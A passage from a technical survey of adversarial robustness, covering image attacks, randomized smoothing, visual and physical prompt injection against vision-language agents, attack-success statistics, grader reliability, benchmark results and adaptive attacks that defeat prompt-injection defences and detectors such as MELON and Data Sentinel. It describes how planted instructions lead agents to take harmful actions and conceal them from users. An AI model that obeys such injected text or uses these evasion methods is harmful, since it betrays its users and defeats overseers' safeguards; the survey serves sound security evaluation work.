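*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the leading model. MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%. So after about seven years of progress, an attacker limited to barely visible changes can still defeat the best model on roughly one picture in four. Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. With 100 categories instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a model with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

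Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, which papers on defences seldom report clearly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of pictures right, and the leading robust model makes about twelve times as many mistakes when there is no attack, although some of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. An organisation that expects few attacks could lose more from these mistakes than it gains in protection.

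Adversarial training with a ten-step attack in the inner loop takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their leading model, which sorts tiny images into ten categories, on 300 million synthetic pictures. From a series of smaller training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The forecast assumes the training methods of the time, and better methods could reduce the computation needed.

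In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also scored only about 90% on these altered pictures. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The limit of 8 levels was supposed to keep the right answer the same, but even for pictures it doesn't always do so.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training does not rule out a stronger attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance of the original picture. The method makes many copies of a picture and adds different random noise to each. An ordinary classifier labels the copies, and the system answers with the most common label. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method, whereas the randomness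 in several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke only made the attacker's search harder.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the classifier gives the leading label with probability pA, and no other label has a probability above pB. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

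The reason is easiest to follow with two labels. When an attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier a shift of size d would affect most. Even with that classifier, the probability of the leading label falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.3 can reduce the probability from 90% to about 75%. A shift of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, where the majority could change. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's design, so the method works with very large networks.

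R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one value by 163 of its 255 levels, a thousand values by about 5 levels each, or all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photograph by less than half a level each. RobustBench's ImageNet test permits changes of 4 levels to every value, which can add up to a distance of about 6.1, so a certificate of 0.64 covers only a small part of that test.

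More noise gives larger certificates but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

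The guarantee does not cover changes larger than R, which include many rotations, stickers and signs. Within R, it means that the label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong. The system must also estimate pA and pB by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the image, which makes each certificate slow to compute and leaves a small chance that it is wrong. More copies reduce that chance but take longer to run.

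### Pictures that language models read

Vision-language models accept pictures along with text. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the numbers that represent the text. An attacker can adjust the pixels, as in attacks on image classifiers, or put words in the picture for the model to read.

Attackers can still fool current models by adjusting an image's pixels. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack that alters one picture so that a model mistakes it for another. The attackers had no access to the inner workings of the target models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the strongest earlier method. On GPT-5.6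 Luna, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%, so a test with the older methods would have made that model look much safer than it was.

Attacks of this kind can also target agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. *MIP against Agent* (2025) hid alterations in a desktop background to try to make agents exhaust the computer's memory or open an explicit website.

The attack on GPT-5.6 and the other commercial models relied on transfer, where an attack built on one model also works on another. Transfer is less dependable when the goal is a jailbreak. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that earlier picture-based jailbreaks hardly transferred, even when attackers built them on eight models at once, whereas text jailbreaks sometimes worked on every attempt against a new model. Attacks that make a model misread a picture may transfer more easily than attacks that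 make it break its developer's rules. But the experiments also used different models and methods, which may explain part of the difference.

Some models resist attacks much better than others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), one attack succeeded about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when it could make larger changes. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than their GPT-4.1 predecessors. But a model that resists one family of attacks may not resist another. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran fixed sets of image-based attacks against fifteen models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 resisted the attack that worked best on almost all the others, but were particularly vulnerable to a different one.

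### Words in pictures and signs in the street

Some models are less likely to comply with a harmful request when it appears in an image than when it is typed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compared 1,000 harmful prompts as typed text and as text in images. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed prompts and 8% of the images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47% and 22%. Two other models, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL, were about equally vulnerable to both. For an image attack to work, the model must also be able to read the text. Text 6 pixels high almost never worked, and heavy blurring or similar damage cut success by 34% to 96%.

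Signs with readable text can misdirect machines that use a vision-language model to choose their actions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed such signs in *CHAI*. In simulations, the most effective signs succeeded 95.5% of the time against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against a drone making an emergency landing. In physical tests, a small robotic vehicle followed the signs in at least 87% of trials in the attack's best case. The signs also worked on other models more than 70% of the time on average.

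A sign's appearance mattered as well as its wording. In one example, the driving system ignored a sign that read "Proceed" and stopped for pedestrians. When Burbano and colleagues changed only the sign's colours, the system drove on. They assumed that the attacker knew the system's prompt and could practise on the model beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes an attack that needs no access to the user's request or the model's internals. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies written notes left in a robot arm's workspace.

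A defence can't ignore all text in a scene, because some of it matters. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a defence that checks whether a sign is relevant and consistent with the rest of the scene. In one street scene, the unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, while the protected one drove straight on. In another, the unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign. For drone landings, the defence checked a sign's claim about a rooftop against whether people were visible there. These are individual cases, so they don't establish a failure rate.

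*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested a defence for models that answer questions about pictures. The defence needs no access to the model's internals. It finds text likely to influence the answer, replaces it with two different pieces of irrelevant text and checks whether the model's answers agree. Across three sets of misleading images and four models, the harm rate was 0.5% to 1.1% and the recovery rate was 67.9% to 75.0%, which left roughly a quarter to a third of the cases unrepaired.

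### Web pages that agents see

Agents that browse the web encounter pop-ups and advertisements that anyone could have written. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested 306 cases in which a web page displayed malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% of the time against agents that control a browser. Existing defences gave limited protection.

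The instructions in those tests openly stated what the attacker wanted. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to an attacker's page or started a download. Its destination appeared only in the page's code, so a defence that inspects the screenshot cannot check it.

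Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built 360 pages containing malicious pop-ups and tested defences that detect suspicious content, check each action against the user's task, or add warnings to the agent's prompt. The attacker knew how the defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, such as entering text on a false sign-in page, before the defence raised an alarm. The average success rate was 91.87% across ten set-ups for computer-controlling agents and 91.99% across eleven for browser agents. Some of the browser defences could read the page's text as well as the screenshot. The attacks worked without subtle changes to pixels, which the test excluded.

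### What carries over to text

Defences for language models, like those for image models, need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them. A detector that caught 98.5% of attacks on images of digits stopped none once the attacker took it into account, and adaptive attackers have since broken a dozen defences for language models in a similar way. Adversarial training also has the same limit on text as on images. Edelman and colleagues' small model learned to resist the kind of imitation used in its training, but not another kind.

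The guarantees do not apply to text, because they depend on a limit to how much the attacker may change. A small enough change to a picture nearly always leaves the right answer the same, so a defender can specify the permitted changes and require the same label for all of them. Text has no such limit, because adding "not" to a sentence in a CV can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. An applicant who wants to plant an instruction also writes the whole document, so there is no original to compare it with.

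A developer could still write Mądry and colleagues' formula for text, with S as the set of all documents an applicant might send. But the inner step would have to search an enormous set of word sequences, which can't be changed in small, continuous steps. The developer would also need to know the right response to each document, whereas an altered picture usually keeps its original label. A certificate against a limited set of edits, such as swapping up to five words, is possible in principle, but an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

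The same problem applies to language models that take images as input. A pop-up or a printed sign changes far more of the image than the tests on RobustBench allow. When a supplier quotes a robust accuracy for a drone's camera system, the figure measures resistance to small pixel changes, not whether the drone will follow instructions on a poster.

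## Choosing the attacker and the measure

RobustBench scores are easy to compare because every classifier on the leaderboard faces the same attacks, with the same limit on how far each pixel may change. Language models have no equivalent standard, so their testers must define the threat model themselves: who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and can control, and how many tries the attacker gets. They must also decide what counts as a success and who grades the results.

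### The attacker's position and knowledge

A job applicant who hides text in a CV can change only that document and never sees the screening tool's reply. A recruiter who tries to jailbreak the same tool can type anything and read every answer. A low success rate for one attacker is weak evidence that the other would also fail, so a test report should state which attacker it tested.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) specified their attacker in unusual detail for a public contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The attacker controls a fixed part of one email, file or web page that an agent reads during an ordinary task. The attacker sees the whole conversation up to that point and has a specific action they want the agent to take. They can see which tools the agent has already used, but not the tools' full definitions. The agent then responds once, so the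 attacker cannot build on its answer.

A real attacker would usually first have to discover much of what the contestants knew, such as the ID of a particular email. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn. But a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

Attackers also differ in how much they can learn from the model:

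- With full access, they have the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a prompt make the forbidden answer more likely, much as attackers on image classifiers use the gradient.
- With output scores, they see the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. They can tell that a change has helped even while the model still refuses.
- With outputs only, they see the reply and nothing else.

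If a company keeps its model's weights secret, its tests can reasonably exclude attackers who have full access to the model. They still need to include attackers who develop a prompt on an open model and then send it to the secret one. If the company's model is itself open, anyone can have full access, so the tests should include attackers who do.

### How many tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

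1 − (1 − p)^k

For an attack that works 0.1% of the time, this gives 1% after 10 tries, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

The right value of k depends on how many tries the system allows an attacker. A job applicant may get one try per vacancy, while a chatbot user can automate thousands. Limiting use and quickly closing suspicious accounts reduce k. An attacker can also spread the tries over many victims by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes, and may need only one try to work.

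Many published comparisons ignore k, the number of tries an attack gets at each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The established method got one response to each harmful request, while the new method got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

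Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent each one 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In a study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an 88% success rate on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is not reliable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

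### Attempts and scenarios

People who test agents usually make many attempts in each of several scenarios. A scenario specifies the user's task, where the attacker can write and what harmful action the attacker wants. The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

The two rates can differ greatly on the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 covers 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios, so the attempt-level rate was 0.07% and the scenario-level rate was 14%.

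Five attempts succeeded against another model, Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, though with so few successes neither difference means much. The attempt-level rate matters more to someone worried about a single malicious email, and the scenario-level rate to someone who expects a persistent attacker.

The formula for k tries can be badly wrong when it uses an average over scenarios. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a nearly 100% chance of success within 200 attempts, but the attacker succeeded in only 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic's later tests used 14 scenarios, and 11 of 14 is 78.6%. If these tests used the same number, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts.

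The gap can arise when an attack's chance of success varies between scenarios. If an attack has a 1% chance in every scenario, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success in each. If it has a 10% chance in one scenario out of ten and never works in the others, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each scenario will almost certainly break only that one, so the scenario-level rate is 10%. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from failures will do better on later attempts than on the first.

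A lower single-attempt success rate may not help against a persistent attacker. In the same test, single attempts succeeded 28.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.8% of the time against its successor, Opus 4.6, but within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against both models.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a better way to extrapolate. They assume that the success probability varies from one harmful request to another according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From n attempts at each request, they estimate the success rate within a larger number N:

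success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how much success rates vary across requests, and it is small when many requests almost never succeed. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 76%. If all the requests were equally hard, the estimate would be 99.4%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were accurate to two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Their estimate assumes that repeated attempts at the same request are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

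### What counts as success

In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, but a planted instruction gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

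Whether an attack stays hidden from the user matters when the user could still undo the damage. If the action is irreversible, such as a payment, a buyer assessing a defence should count it as a success for the attacker even if the user notices. Counting these cases can raise the measured attack success rate but never lower it.

The denominator matters too. In its February tests of browser agents, Anthropic counted only the injections the agent had viewed. Otherwise, an agent too weak to reach the malicious page would have looked secure.

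Some jailbreak tests count harmless answers as successes because the requests were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two permitted. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so some of those successes were probably correct answers to permitted requests.

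### Who grades the attacks

A program can check whether an agent made a payment or deleted a file. Dziemian and colleagues checked harmful actions this way wherever they could, and used a language model to score the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and similar criteria. They chose the pass mark of 7 based on experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

It is harder to decide whether a written answer is harmful. Human graders are slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on a model. Two figures describe how well the model grades: precision, the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags.

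*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 for a classifier built for grading. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. At these rates, the classifier would flag about 117 answers, and the chat model with the lowest recall would flag 6 or 7. The same attack would therefore appear to succeed about 12% of the time when graded by the classifier and less than 1% when graded by that chat model.

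*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. Its researchers ran five common attack methods on four open models and collected 6,642 responses that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22% (the paper swaps the two percentages). Four other graders then labelled a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average did little better than chance. One grader had already flagged every response in this set, so it contained more hard cases than a typical test. That may explain much of the difference from Gao's results.

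Combining graders did not solve the problem. For several kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Grading errors also accumulate with repeated tries. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successful attacks, an attack that is refused all 392 times still has a 98% chance of appearing to succeed at least once. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that relied most on repetition had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the grader's precision and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

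Even a grader with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make one look safer. If α now stands for the true success rate, the rate a grader reports is on average

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. On one system, the TPR is 76% and the FPR is 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the measured success rate is 60%. They advise researchers to measure the grader's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

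*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found that reported success can depend more on the grader than on the attack. It proposes replacing the grader's single judgement with a series of simpler tasks for a language model. This method reduces false alarms but misses more real successes, and the paper reports tests only on small models.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a security company, worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers on a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The September 2026 version has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use through a graphical interface. The attacker tries to steal private data, destroy data, take over a system or trigger an unwanted payment. The 1,804 attacks came from public contests, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on several models.

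Anthropic published these results for the probability that an attacker succeeds within k attempts:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best score, 9.2% at k = 15, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. The Claude models tested are not the latest, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

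Fable 5.1's score is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Even if every run were independent, the true single-attempt rate for these attacks could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.16%. The average also combines uses with different rates. At k = 15, the rate was 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for graphical interfaces. The last figure is the most relevant to a company that wants an agent to operate its computers.

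Opus 5 appeared to get worse between two editions of the benchmark. Its attack success rate at k = 15 was 2.0% in July, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, and 4.8% in September. The July edition had nine fewer scenarios and only 1,130 attacks. In September, Anthropic also left on some filters that have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer certain requests. Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5% in July, so its answers may have raised the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the new attacks from that of the older model.

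The September scores can be compared with one another because they come from the same attacks. They indicate that these attacks work less often against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 5 when each runs with its filters and fallback model. Opus 5's July score can't be compared with Fable 5.1's September score, and the change in Opus 5's own score doesn't mean that the model became weaker.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their dedicated protection against prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have included such protection. Models that contestants had attacked directly usually do worse because some attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic left those models out of the September comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody designed any of the attacks specifically for Fable 5.1.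 In a separate coding test, an automated attacker trained on the 40 test scenarios succeeded in 38 of them, but only when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was answering. It failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The formula overestimates the effect of repetition in another of the benchmark's results. In July, single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula gives 38% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

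### Which model was running

Fallback models can make it unclear what a test measured. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them. In the September benchmark, Opus 4.8 handled 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of the coding runs. Its attack success rate there was 0.06%, almost the same as Fable 5.1's own rate of 0.07%. A buyer should test the whole product, including the fallback, and ask for new results whenever the supplier changes the fallback.

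A wrong setting can also invalidate a comparison. Many models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they act. Anthropic's earlier system cards gave separate results with and without thinking, from tests that Gray Swan ran with its automated attacker. Gray Swan later discovered that, for the newest Claude models, the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. This happened because the default in Anthropic's software had changed and the test program had not turned thinking off.

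In July, thinking seemed to make little difference to Opus 5 in graphical interfaces, with attempt-level attack success rates of 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without. The corrected September rates were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Anthropic had also started including fallback models by then, so the correction may not explain the whole change. A customer who relied on the July figures and turned thinking off to save money would have had no reliable evidence that this was safe.

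### What a zero means

In July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards enabled. One news report carried the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is good, but the true success rate could still be well above zero.

If attacks succeed in a share r of scenarios, the probability that none succeed in n independent scenarios is (1 − r)^n. This probability is about 5% when r is 3/n, so the rule of three uses 3/n as the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate after n tests without a success. For 129 scenarios, the limit is about 2.3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent scenarios without a success.

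Anthropic's attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so it is safer to divide 3 by 129, which gives 2.3%, than by 1,290, which gives 0.23%. Even the 2.3% assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations a customer will face, but Anthropic chose them by hand.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. An earlier version of Gray Swan's automated attacker had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in graphical interfaces. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

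### What the defence costs legitimate users

A system that refuses every request will resist every attack, so an attack success rate is informative only alongside the system's utility and false-positive rate. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly blocks or flags. Agents with the ASIDE defence, for example, failed most of their tasks, so a low attack success rate for them would mean little.

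In July, Anthropic tested coding agents for misuse by giving each model 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, and Opus 5 refused 89.0%. But Sonnet 5 completed only 91.6% of the legitimate requests, while Opus 5 completed 99.8%. A buyer who compared only the refusals would have chosen Sonnet 5, and would have had about 8 more failures in every 100 legitimate requests than with Opus 5.

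When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can flag more innocent people than attackers. Suppose 1% of 10,000 CVs contain hidden text, roughly the share that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 95 applicants who hid text and 198 who did not. About two-thirds of the flagged applicants would be innocent, so the employer should not reject anyone because of a flag alone.

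Suppliers don't always publish the false-positive rate a buyer needs. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That percentage combines correct and mistaken interventions, so it does not give that rate.

The February system card for Opus 4.6 reports both sides of the trade-off between false positives and successful attacks. Anthropic's updated safeguards for its browser agents produced 15 times fewer false positives in real use than the old ones. At least one attack succeeded in one of 389 test scenarios (0.26%) with the old safeguards, and in three (0.77%) with the new ones.

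## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

A static test runs a fixed set of known attacks, usually written without the defence in mind. Once the defence is in use, attackers can study it and change their approach, as they did with detectors for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models against attackers who adapted in this way. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

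### Four kinds of attacker

The attackers all worked in a loop. They proposed some attack texts, scored how each one did against the defended system, selected the most promising and used those to write the next batch. They differed mainly in how they produced new texts:

- The gradient attacker used the model's gradient to choose replacement tokens. Gradients are a less reliable guide with text than with images, because a small change of wording can have unpredictable effects, and the researchers used this attacker against only one defence.
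- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that wrote an attack, saw the reply and a score, and revised the attack over five rounds. Training then adjusted its weights to favour the kinds of text that had scored well.
- The search attacker kept a pool of earlier attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write new versions of them, eight at a time. Another model scored each result from 1 to 10. The search had up to 800 tries per scenario.
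- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

Automatic scores can be misleading. In one test, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing any real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

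They tested most of the defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office and travel tasks. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column counts only scenarios where the search succeeded:

| Defence | Utility | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
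| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The static test used one standard attack template, so the search's extra tries account for part of the difference between the two attack columns. But the search usually needed far fewer than 800 tries.

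### Instructions added to the prompt

The easiest defences to deploy change only the prompt. With spotlighting, the developer puts markers around part of the text so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it. RPO is aimed at jailbreaks. A program searches for wording that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks, and the developer adds that wording to every prompt.

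Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two methods, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% came from a model that was already trained to resist injection. Adding spotlighting to that model cut the success rate of static attacks from 5% to 1%, but the search still succeeded 99% of the time.

Spotlighting and sandwiching both direct the model's attention to the user's task. Many successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step the task required, so a model focused on the task still had a reason to carry it out. RPO failed because its wording was optimised against a fixed set of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attacker 96%.

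Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, but their own results include an exception. With GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the attack harder on this model, though they expect a larger search budget to raise the success rate, and single runs of the search vary a good deal.

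### Training on known attacks

Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

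In most of the attacks on StruQ and similar defences, the attacker's text imitated a developer's system prompt. Edelman and colleagues described this weakness to imitation.

Meta SecAlign did slow the search down. It was built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, against which the search succeeded every time with a median of 14 tries. Against Meta SecAlign, the median rose to 37. The extra tries would hardly matter to an attacker who can practise freely, but they might matter to one who risks detection with each attempt.

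Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers held up better because their training generated new attacks at every step. The three defences for language models relied on attacks their developers had produced with fixed rules and optimisation, and the adaptive attackers soon found other attacks.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that inspects text and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public.

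The search attacker received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could tell when a new version looked less suspicious. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office notes and contained nothing obviously harmful. A detector strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notes.

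PIGuard did better, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI reduced task completion by just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, because detectors are easy to deploy and need no changes to the main model.

### Checks the attacker does not know about

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information that the attacker is supposed to lack. Data Sentinel gives a second model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, and the system flags the text. The reinforcement-learning attacker got round this by redefining the task in a way that still let the second model repeat the key. For example, it got a model meant to judge whether a text was positive or negative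 to classify spam instead. These attacks passed the check in every case, and the defended model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason for it, so MELON treats the material as malicious.

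The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without knowing this design. Some of its attacks happened to work only while the agent was carrying out the user's real request, so the second run showed nothing unusual. When the researchers gave the attacker a full description of MELON, it learned to write such attacks deliberately, and its success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, but this benefit lasts only until somebody publishes or guesses the design.

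### What people found that the search missed

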